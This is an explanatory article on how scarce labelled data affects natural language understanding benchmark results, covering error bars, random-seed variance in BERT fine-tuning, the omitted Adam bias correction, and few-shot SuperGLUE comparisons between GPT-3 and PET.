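# Low-resource natural language understanding: what scarce annotation does to benchmark results

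## What a benchmark score depends on when labels are scarce

Natural language understanding systems try to work out what a text means, for example to answer a question about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers track progress with benchmarks. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes the task, which is the skill of interest, from the benchmark, which is one attempt to measure that skill with a particular dataset and metric. The dataset consists of inputs, each paired with a label, which is the answer assigned by a person or some substitute for a person. The metric is most often accuracy, the share of inputs on which the system's answer matches the label.

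A score of 70% depends on the system, but also on who wrote the examples, how many there were, and what the researchers did with them before computing the score. Some of these influences become too small to matter with hundreds of thousands of labels, but with a few hundred they can easily be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

### Who writes the examples

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset for this task built from photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, wrote three new sentences for each caption, one for each label. In the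 example from their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since the dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

The worker started with the label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so any habits people have when inventing contradictions end up in the data.

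For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label independently, and the final label needed three of the five votes. All five people agreed on only 58% of these pairs, and no label got three votes on about 2%, so even a carefully checked answer key contains some disagreement.

Besides crowd workers, benchmark sources include questions that people typed into Google and sentences that experts wrote by hand. Expert labels are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts whose labelling took an estimated $2 million of work by law students and experienced attorneys, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

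### Training, development and test sets

Benchmark makers usually divide the labelled examples into three parts. A system learns from the training set. Researchers hold the development set out of training and use it to choose settings, prompts or the best of several runs. The test set is for the final score only. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 in each of the other two sets, far more than a low-resource benchmark has.

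*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine English tasks from existing datasets into one benchmark with a public leaderboard. To get a test score, users upload predictions to a server, which returns a score for each task and the unweighted average of those scores. The tasks count equally even though one has 146 test items and another has 391,000, so a single item in the smaller task moves the average thousands of times as much as an item in the larger one.

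By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks, nearly half of which have fewer than 1,000 training examples. It also limited submissions to two a day and six a month, because unlimited submissions would let someone pick whichever system happened to score best on the test set, in effect using it as a second development set. Models have long since saturated both benchmarks (Bowman and Dahl described them that way in 2021), but their small tasks are still useful for studying how scarce labels affect scores.

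RTE, short for Recognizing Textual Entailment, is a small task that appears in both. It is natural language inference with two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". In one item, the premise reports the death of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The hypothesis is true, but the premise doesn't establish it, so the right label is "not entailment". Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists 2,490 training examples for RTE, 277 development examples and 3,000 test examples.

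### Fine-tuning and prompting

Hardly anyone now trains a language system from scratch on as few examples as RTE's 2,490. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern that most work in the following years copied. They first pretrained a neural network on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and training the network to fill them in, which requires no human labels. They then fine-tuned it by adding a small output layer and training the whole network on the labelled examples of one task. The larger version of BERT has 340 million adjustable numbers, and fine-tuning on RTE adjusts all of them using only those 2,490 examples.

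A fine-tuned model's score depends partly on chance, because the new output layer starts from random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Runs with different seeds generally give different results, while runs with the same seed should match if the hardware and software are also the same. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning of the larger model "sometimes unstable" on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run with the best score on the development set.

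Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes a description of the task, possibly with some solved examples, and the model continues the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompting (a description and no examples), one-shot (one example) and few-shot (typically 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's input). It reports that fine-tuning usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Other authors use "few-shot learning" more broadly, for learning a task from a handful of labelled examples through either prompting or fine-tuning. The broader sense is more useful for considering how many labels a result required.

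A few-shot score can depend on more labels than those in the prompt, because the development set is labeled too. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, tried several numbers of prompt examples on the development set, where a task had one, and ran the best on the test set. A method that does this with 32 examples in its prompt and several hundred in its development set has used several hundred labels.

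### Two kinds of scarcity

"Low-resource" can mean that a task has few labelled examples, or that a whole language does. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) covers both, and notes that many specialised tasks are short of labels even in English. The survey found no agreed threshold for calling a task low-resource. One study of grammatical tagging limited its annotators to two hours of work, while a study of text generation described 350,000 labelled examples as low-resource.

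"Low-resource" is applied just as loosely to languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers and found the term or a close equivalent applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. They then scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for them, including text, models and benchmarks. Nearly three quarters scored below 10.

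A shortage of labels for an English task is mostly a shortage of money or expert time. For many other languages, there are also few people who could do the labelling, and *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) includes human as well as digital resources among the things researchers mean by "low-resource". Repeating SNLI's five-vote label check in such a language requires five people who read it well and have the time. If nobody has written a test for a language, there is no score at all. The broadest model in Massoud and Ahmadi's index is listed as having training data in 1,849 languages, while the broadest benchmark covers 204 and tests translation. Massoud and Ahmadi call the claim that a model handles a language in this gap "fundamentally unverifiable".

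### Where the labels go

Researchers with a fixed number of labelled examples must divide them among training, model selection and testing, so using more for one leaves fewer for the others. CommitmentBank, a natural language inference task in SuperGLUE, has 557 examples, split into 250 for training, 57 for development and 250 for testing.

When the training set is too small, the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on the random seed and on which examples the set contains. Someone who runs an old method and a new method once each can't tell whether the new method is better or just had a luckier run.

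A small development set makes model selection (choosing among settings, prompts or runs by their scores) depend partly on chance. CommitmentBank has 57 development items, so each is worth 1.75 points of accuracy, and two settings three points apart differ by about two answers. The winner's development score is also too high on average, because a setting tends to win partly by being good and partly by being lucky on those items. A researcher who reports the same development score used to choose the winner therefore tends to overstate its accuracy. This is tempting with GLUE and SuperGLUE, because the server limits test submissions but researchers can compute development scores as often as they like.

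When the test set is small, a better system may score no higher than a worse one, or even lower. A statistical power analysis estimates how large a test set must be to reliably show a gain of a given size, and it starts from the error in a single score.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Accuracy on the test estimates accuracy on that population, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two.

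For a system that is right with probability *p*, each item contributes a 1 or a 0, and the variance of that contribution is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent items has a variance *n* times smaller. Taking the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If a system gets 70% of the 277 RTE development items right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277) = 0.0275, or about 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 5.4 points, so the data are compatible with a true accuracy from about 65% to about 75%.

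The same 70% on other sets gives:

| Labelled set | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank, development | 57 | 6.1 | ± 11.9 |
| RTE, development | 277 | 2.8 | ± 5.4 |
| RTE, test | 3,000 | 0.8 | ± 1.6 |
| SNLI, test | 10,000 | 0.5 | ± 0.9 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many items. RTE would need 1,108 development items to cut the error from 5.4 points to 2.7.

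The formula also puts a rough size on the luck in model selection. Suppose five settings are equally good, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher picks the best of them on 277 items. If their errors were independent, the winner would show about 73% on average, a gain of three points from nothing. (All five face the same items, so in practice their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller. It doesn't go away.)

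The simple formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a standard error of zero to any system that gets every item right, which is absurd for a test of only 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For RTE at 70% accuracy, the Wilson interval runs from 64.4% to 75.1%, so the simple formula is still fine with 277 items and a middling accuracy. Whether the items are independent matters more. When many questions depend on one passage, a system that misreads the passage loses several at once, and Miller found a reading test on which accounting for this tripled the standard error.

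The interval also depends on which claim it is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on those 277 RTE items alone has no sampling error, but almost nobody cares only about those items, and a claim that a system is better at inference is about the wider population.

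Finally, the formula applies to one finished system, so it leaves out variation between seeds. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) divide the variation in a score into model-side variation (seeds, data order and randomly sampled answers) and data-side variation (which test items were drawn), and warn that counting only one understates the total. Because the variances add, if scores varied with the seed by a standard deviation of 2 points, combining that with RTE's 2.8 would give a total of about 3.4. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing error bars, papers still largely report scores without them.

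### Noise and systematic error

The effects described in the last few paragraphs are all noise. They raise a score on one occasion and lower it on another, and they average out. More test items reduce the noise from the data, and more runs reduce the noise from the model.

Systematic error is consistently in the same direction. The standard example is an annotation artefact, a pattern left by the way people wrote or labelled the data that predicts the answer without the intended skill. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that SNLI workers tended to use "not" when writing contradictions. A model trained on such data can learn that "not" means contradiction and ignore the premise. Collecting more data from the same workers under the same instructions adds more examples of the same pattern.

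Suppose one word gives away the answer to 40% of the items in a two-label test, and a model has learned only that word. It gets those items right and half of the rest by guessing, for a score of 70%. Increasing the test from 277 items to 27,700 from the same source shrinks the margin of error from 5.4 points to about half a point, but the model still can't do inference. Detecting this requires hiding the premise and checking whether the score holds, or rewriting the test so that the word no longer predicts the answer.

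## Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times with only the random seed changed

Most fine-tuning papers report one run or the best of a few, so readers can't tell how much the results would change in a rerun. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured this variation for the larger version of BERT. They did 2,100 runs in all, changing only the random seed and keeping the pretrained weights, training data and all other settings fixed.

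### The grid of seeds

Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for the output layer's starting weights and for the order of the training examples, and ran every combination. They used 25 initialisations and 25 data orders, or 625 runs per task, on three small GLUE tasks: RTE, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). On SST, a larger set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they used 15 of each, or 225 runs. Each run made three passes (epochs) over the training data in batches of 16 examples. The output layer holds only 2,048 of BERT's 340 million weights, so the initialisation seed set the starting values of 0.0006% of the model's weights.

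| Task | Training examples | Development examples | Standard deviation over runs | Two earlier published scores | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 277 | 6.9 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 409 | 6.1 | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 1,043 | 10.1 | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 |
| SST | 67,000 | 873 | 0.3 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 |

(RTE and SST scores are accuracies. MRPC's score averages accuracy with F1, which balances missed positives against false ones. CoLA's is a correlation multiplied by 100, on which guessing scores 0.)

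The standard deviation on RTE is nearly 7 points, compared with 0.3 on SST. On the small tasks, some runs diverged, meaning that training went wrong partway and the model ended up scoring about what it would get by always giving the most common label, which is 53% on RTE. Instead of a bell curve, the scores therefore form two clusters, one of working models and one of failures, and much of the spread comes from the distance between the clusters.

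On RTE, the best BERT run beat the model's earlier published scores by about 7 points. On MRPC, the best run scored 91.4, higher than the published scores of three newer models: XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). This comparison favors BERT because nobody had run the newer models hundreds of times, and Dodge and colleagues expected that similar reruns would raise the newer models' scores too.

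Fixing one of the two seeds and varying the other only lowers the standard deviation on RTE from 6.9 points to 6.6 or 6.7, which leaves over 90% of the variance. Most of the variation comes from the particular combination of seeds.

Dodge and colleagues also found that some seeds are better than others, because the difference between the best and worst seed of each kind was statistically significant on every task. But the best and worst of 25 seeds will differ even if all 25 are equally good, and by a rough calculation that gap alone would typically produce a p-value near 0.005. Several of the reported values are about that size, such as 0.003 for data orders on RTE and 0.007 for initialisations on CoLA. The values for initialisations on MRPC and RTE, and for data orders on SST, are well below it. Initialisation seed 12 came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. It could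 be compared across all four tasks because each has two labels, so the same 2,048 starting weights fit any of them. The probability that some seed would finish in the top three on all four by chance is about 1 in 200.

Failing runs are usually recognizable early, so finishing them wastes computing. With enough computing for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan Dodge and colleagues found was to start 41, score them 30% of the way through, and finish only the best 11. This saves computing but not labels, because every decision about which run to keep uses the development set.

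### The expected best of *n* runs

The best run's score means little unless the reader knows how many runs it was chosen from. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) had already presented a way to account for the number of runs when reporting results, and the BERT study used this method.

Suppose someone makes *n* independent runs and keeps the best. Write *V* for the score of a single run. The best of *n* is at most *v* only if every one of the runs scores at most *v*, so

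P(best ≤ *v*) = P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ

The chance that the best is exactly *v* is the chance that it's at most *v* minus the chance that it's below *v*. Multiplying each possible score by that chance and adding up gives the expected best:

E(best of *n*) = Σ *v* × [ P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ ]

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the method substitutes the proportions among the runs already made.

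Take five runs that scored 60, 66, 68, 70 and 72. Their mean is 67.2, which is what to expect from one run. For the best of two, the chance that both draws are at most 60 is (1/5)² = 1/25. The chance that both are at most 66 is (2/5)² = 4/25, so the chance that the best is exactly 66 is 3/25. Continuing in the same way gives weights of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 twenty-fifths:

(60 × 1 + 66 × 3 + 68 × 5 + 70 × 7 + 72 × 9) / 25 = 69.4

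Running twice and reporting the better score therefore raises the result by 2.2 points here, with no change to the method. The best of five runs scores 71.2.

That last figure is below 72, the best score of the five runs, because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) points out that this makes the estimate too low on average and proposes drawing without replacement. For two draws, that means averaging the better score in each of the ten distinct pairs, which gives 70.0. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues found that the unbiased version varies more from one set of runs to the next. When they used both versions to compare two text classifiers on 15 to 30 trials each, the unbiased one picked the worse classifier more often. They recommend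 the original formula despite its bias.

Plotting the expected best score against *n* shows how many trials it takes to reach a given result. Which method wins can also depend on *n*. In one comparison in *Show Your Work*, a simple word-counting classifier beat a neural network when each got fewer than 10 trials, but lost with more. For BERT, the curve was still rising at the largest *n* on all four tasks.

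### What the best of 625 is worth

RTE has 277 development items, so the best run's 77.3% is 214 correct answers and the earlier 70.0% is 194. The gain is 20 answers, measured on the same 277 items used to choose the best run.

Picking the best of 625 runs by their scores on 277 items partly fits the choice to those items. If 625 models were all truly 70% accurate and made independent errors, the best would score about 78.5%, because the standard error is 2.75 points and the highest of 625 draws lands about 3.1 standard errors above the mean. Real runs face the same items and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation, perhaps by a lot. Still, a score of 77.3 chosen this way doesn't establish that the best run is any better on new text than a typical working run.

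Testing the best runs on new items would show whether they are really better. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) ran this kind of test on image classifiers, using 60,000 copies that differed only in their seeds and test images split into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by just 0.02 points, so their higher scores on the first half were luck. Jordan concluded the same about the smaller version of BERT, where any gain from choosing the best of many runs would come from overfitting the development set. Jordan also found that runs of the larger version do differ in quality, so it makes sense to try several.

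In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) split the development set of each small task in half, chose the best run on one half and scored it on the other. With more runs to choose from, the score on the first half kept rising, as it must when the best run is chosen on that half. The score on the second half rose at first, then started to fall with too many runs. If the choice among runs reflected only noise, the second score should stay flat, so the fall may be an accident of using 50 runs and, for RTE, halves of about 138 items. The lack of further gain is more reliable than the fall. Zhang and colleagues recommend 5 or 10 runs.

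### Why runs fail

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) argue in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* that the instability is not caused by small training sets or by catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task erases what a network already knew. By 2020 researchers usually blamed one or the other.

To test whether forgetting explained the failures, they took three failed and three successful RTE runs and measured how well each model could still fill in missing words, the task BERT learned in pretraining. The failed models had got much worse at it, but the damage was near the top of the network, and restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to undo it. The successful models had also forgotten a little. The failed models' error on their own training examples had stayed at chance level. They hadn't learned RTE at all, so learning it can't have caused the forgetting.

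To test the effect of training set size, Mosbach and colleagues cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) to 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full sets. But three epochs on 1,000 examples is only about 190 steps (updates of the weights), compared with about 19,600 on the full QNLI set. When they trained for as many steps as on the full sets, the extra instability almost disappeared, with no failed runs on MRPC or QNLI and one on CoLA. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data, so the missing labels limited what the models learned, but they had little effect on whether training succeeded.

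The failed runs all had vanishing gradients. A gradient measures how the error would change if a weight moved slightly, and training uses it to adjust that weight. In a failed run, the gradients were close to zero in all but the top layers, so the lower layers got almost no training signal. In a successful run, the gradients also started small but began to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. Mosbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in RoBERTa and ALBERT.

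### Adam's missing correction

Something has to push a run into that state, and the main suspect is the size of the first steps. Nearly everyone trained BERT with Adam, a method that keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient *g* and a running average *v* of its square:

*m*ₜ = β₁ *m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) *g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂ *v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) *g*ₜ²

It then moves the weight by α *m*ₜ / (√*v*ₜ + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The standard values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

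Both averages start at zero, so early on they are too small. After one step, *m* is only 0.1*g* and *v* is only 0.001*g*². The original Adam corrects for this by dividing *m*ₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and *v*ₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate by

√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

The code released with BERT left the correction out, and several popular libraries copied the omission. Because *v* catches up much more slowly than *m*, the denominator stays too small for a long time and the steps are too large. The first step is 3.2 times the intended size, the tenth 6.5 times, and the hundredth still 3.2 times. Three epochs on RTE take about 467 steps, and the last is 1.6 times the intended size. On a dataset with hundreds of thousands of examples, nearly all of training happens after the excess has become negligible.

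This also explains why adding steps stabilized the 1,000-example runs. BERT's learning rate warms up from zero to its full value over the first 10% of the steps. With 190 steps, the warm-up ends around step 19, when uncorrected Adam's updates are 6.3 times as large as they should be. With 19,600 steps, it ends around step 1,960, when the updates are only 8% too large. Fine-tuning on small datasets looked unstable because researchers trained for a fixed number of epochs, which meant fewer steps when there were fewer examples.

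Zhang and colleagues found the same fault independently and tested it with 50 seeds. Without the correction, 48% of RTE runs finished below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The correction sharply reduced the spread on all four tasks they tried. They list Dodge and colleagues among the users of the uncorrected version, so the results of the 2,100 runs partly reflect the missing correction as well as BERT itself.

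### What the repair was worth

Mosbach and colleagues' repair is to restore the correction, keep the learning rate small, and train for 20 epochs instead of 3. They compared it with the standard recipe and with Mixout, a method from 2020 that stabilises training by randomly resetting weights to their pretrained values. Each row covers 25 seeds on the development set:

| Task | Recipe | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
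|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Standard | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| RTE | Mixout | 65.3 | 7.9 | 74.4 |
| RTE | Repaired | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | Standard | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 |
| MRPC | Mixout | 87.8 | 3.8 | 91.8 |
| MRPC | Repaired | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | Standard | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 |
| CoLA | Mixout | 51.9 | 20.9 | 64.0 |
| CoLA | Repaired | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

(MRPC's score here is F1 alone.)

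The repair raises the mean score on RTE by 16 points without any new labels. Under the standard recipe, the mean was below the 53% that a model gets by always giving the most common answer. Mixout has the best single run on RTE, but its typical run is worse than the repair's, so the best-run column is misleading on its own.

The missing correction had also made other methods look more effective than they were. Zhang and colleagues retested several techniques that earlier papers had proposed for stabilising BERT, comparing them with a baseline that included the correction, and most of the benefit disappeared. Penalising the model for drifting from its pretrained weights, for example, gave 69.6% on RTE, against 69.5% for plain fine-tuning. Mixout's effect was inconsistent. The clear exception was fine-tuning first on a much larger inference dataset and then on RTE, which reached 81.8% but used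 many extra labels.

Two simple changes helped. Training longer raised the RTE score from 69.5% to 72.3%, and replacing the pretrained weights in the top few layers with random values before fine-tuning raised it to 72.6%. Doing both gave 73.1%, so the two changes largely fix the same problem. The effect was bigger on a three-label inference task cut to 1,000 training examples, where the standard three epochs gave 52.2% and both changes together gave 68.8%. The standard deviation on that task fell from 4.2 points to 0.5.

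### What remains after the repair

The repair prevents nearly all the failures, but accuracy still varies between runs. Mosbach and colleagues plotted 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with various seeds and settings, and found that models with almost the same training error had noticeably different development accuracy. They call this a difference in generalisation, which is how well a model performs on examples it wasn't trained on.

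Some of that difference may come from the small development set. The repaired runs vary by 2.7 points on RTE, and a set of 277 items can produce up to 2.8 points of variation at that accuracy if models of equal quality make errors independently. The true contribution is smaller because some items are easy for every run. The gap could be more serious on unfamiliar data, since runs that score similarly on their own benchmark can differ widely on HANS, a test designed so that shortcuts fail (discussed later with the SNLI artefacts).

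Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2023), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, also cover the dispute after Mosbach and colleagues' paper. Later papers attribute the instability to under-specification, meaning that a small training set is compatible with many solutions and chance determines which one a run reaches. The current version of the survey covers 415 papers that deal with randomness. Of these, 254 only acknowledge the problem, for instance by averaging over a few runs, and just 27 investigate its causes. Papers studying the same setting often contradict each other, including on whether larger models are more stable. The most consistent finding is that more examples reduce the variance, up to a point. This fits Mosbach and colleagues' result, because at a fixed number of epochs more examples also means more training steps, though the survey also covers prompting,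 which has no training steps.

The survey also found that researchers choose the number of repeat runs more or less arbitrarily, from one to thousands, and rarely explain the choice. Few study how the data split affects results, even though those who do tend to rank it as the most important source of variation.

### Five seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE

The failures continued after the correction became widely known. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa, a retrained and improved BERT, with five seeds on 13 tasks. They report a standard deviation in accuracy of 18.22 points for RTE in SuperGLUE and 0.07 points for QQP, a duplicate-question detection task with about 364,000 training examples. The paper calls these figures "variance", but its formula gives standard deviations.

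An 18-point standard deviation almost certainly means that some runs collapsed. The reported mean is 69.6, and two runs at 50% and three at 83% would give a mean of 69.8 and a standard deviation of 16 or 18, depending on whether one divides by five or four. On GLUE's RTE, essentially the same task, the mean was 84.0 and the standard deviation only 0.47. Zhou and colleagues used half the learning rate for that task and a different split of the data, so the higher learning rate is again a plausible cause of the collapse. The number of training examples alone predicts little about the variation between runs. CommitmentBank, with 250 training examples, varied by 1.1 points, while a reading task with 27,000 varied by 12.2.

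The study's "micro" analysis compares individual answers across runs. On GLUE's RTE, two runs gave the same answer 92.8% of the time on average, so they disagreed on about 20 of the 277 items while scoring almost the same overall. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either run, single runs would vary by about 1.1 points. The measured 0.47 therefore looks low by chance, and five seeds are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

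The study reports that two runs on MRPC were both correct on only 52.3% of items, which can't be right. The runs averaged 90.3% accuracy, so two of them can miss at most about 19% of the items between them, and both must be correct on at least 80%. The study uses the 52.3% figure as evidence that consistent answers are often wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also cite Steven Bethard's 2022 analysis of 85 language-processing papers. Over half used random seeds in potentially risky ways, and 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

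### Larger models in 2026

Researchers still fine-tune on small labelled sets, but now with larger models. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which is more than 20 times the size of BERT, on 50 to 5,000 examples from each of 30 tasks. Performance on some tasks improved with the first 50 examples, while on others it hardly improved until the model had seen many more.

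When training goes well, the seed now matters much less than it did for BERT. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs for a baseline built on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. In *AQLoRA* (2026), two ways of fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion weights varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points. But the gains that papers report have also shrunk, so even small variation can exceed them. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored three fixed models on a mix of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, using two fine-tuning seeds. Changing the seed moved each model's average by 0.4 to 0.6 points, but the new method beat its starting model by 0.1 points with one seed and 0.3 with the other.

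Some of this variation would occur even with a fixed seed. In AQLoRA's experiments on phi-1.5, a smaller model, the results of three runs with the same seed spread as widely as those of six runs with different seeds. The software let the graphics chips vary the order of their arithmetic between runs, and the tiny differences this caused grew during training. Three runs were also too few to measure the spread. With three runs of each method, one seemed far less reproducible than the other, with 71 times the variance. With four runs of each, the ratio fell to 1.9, and with six it fell to 1.2.

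Newer models can still collapse when many of their training labels are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 on data in which 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong. The model did no worse than usual with one seed, lost 11% with another, and failed completely with a third. Older models also remain in use, often as baselines for new methods. When *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained RoBERTa with ten seeds on a dataset of arguments, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, and on another dataset one run correctly identified no positive examples.

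The variation between seeds also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used 15 seeds to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on detecting unsafe prompts. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged. One method's standard deviation was five times the other's. To check whether a few bad runs had created the gap between the methods' averages, the study dropped the top and bottom fifth of the seeds, and at least three quarters of the gap remained. Few studies of low-resource languages can run 15 seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on Greek reasoning models, found more variation between three seeds than from any change to the data or training recipe it tested.

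## SuperGLUE with 32 labelled examples per task

Fine-tuning on RTE's 2,490 examples was already unreliable. In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported SuperGLUE results for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, using only 32 labelled examples per task, which were placed in the prompt. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the test sets, compared with 89.3 for the best system trained on all the labels.

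On most of the tasks, each test question came with its own random draw of 32 training examples. With RTE's 3,000 test questions, each training example would appear in about 39 prompts on average. No answer used more than 32 labels, but the overall score averages over thousands of draws, while someone with only 32 labelled examples has just one.

Within months, two researchers at LMU Munich had beaten GPT-3's score with a model 785 times smaller. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2021) applied pattern-exploiting training (PET) to ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million weights. InfoQ (2020), a software news site, reported a win of over 3 points, but that was the margin for iPET, an extended version of the method, while plain PET won by 2.2 points.

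### How PET fills in the blank

ALBERT, like BERT, was pretrained to fill in missing words. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicts these words with an untrained one, while PET keeps the layer and rewrites the task as filling in missing words.

For each task, a person writes a *pattern*, which turns an input into a sentence with a gap, and a *verbalizer*, which assigns a word to each label. One RTE pattern turns the premise "Oil prices fall back" and the hypothesis "Oil prices rise" into "Oil prices rise? __, Oil prices fall back." The verbalizer maps "entailment" to "Yes" and "not entailment" to "No".

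The model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score *s* for the gap. PET ignores all but the verbalizer's words and converts their scores to probabilities:

*q*(label) = exp *s*(word for that label) / Σ exp *s*(word for each label)

If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 3, the model gives "not entailment" a probability of 73%. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right label on the 32 examples.

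Some patterns work much better than others, and 32 examples are too few to tell which, so PET uses every pattern. It fine-tunes three models per pattern because results vary so much between runs. For RTE, which has four patterns, that makes 12 models. Together they label a pool of unlabelled examples, and PET weights each model's scores in proportion to how well its pattern did on the 32 examples before any fine-tuning. The resulting labels are probabilities, such as 80% entailment. PET then trains an ordinary classifier on them, and this classifier is the system tested.

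iPET repeats the labelling step. Each model trains again on examples that a random selection of the other models labelled with high confidence, and the set grows with every round.

Schick and Schütze published their 32-example sets as FewGLUE, along with up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, which they made by removing the labels from SuperGLUE's training sets. Unlabelled text is usually easy to collect, but an unlabelled RTE item is a premise paired with a hypothesis, and somebody had to write or select that pair.

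### The scores

| Task | What the system decides | GPT-3 | PET | iPET | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no, from a passage | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CommitmentBank | Inference, three labels | 63.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 95.4 |
| COPA | Which option is the cause or effect | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
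| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer about a passage is right | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | Which candidate fills a gap | 90.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Average | | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 89.3 |

(These are test scores. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their mean.)

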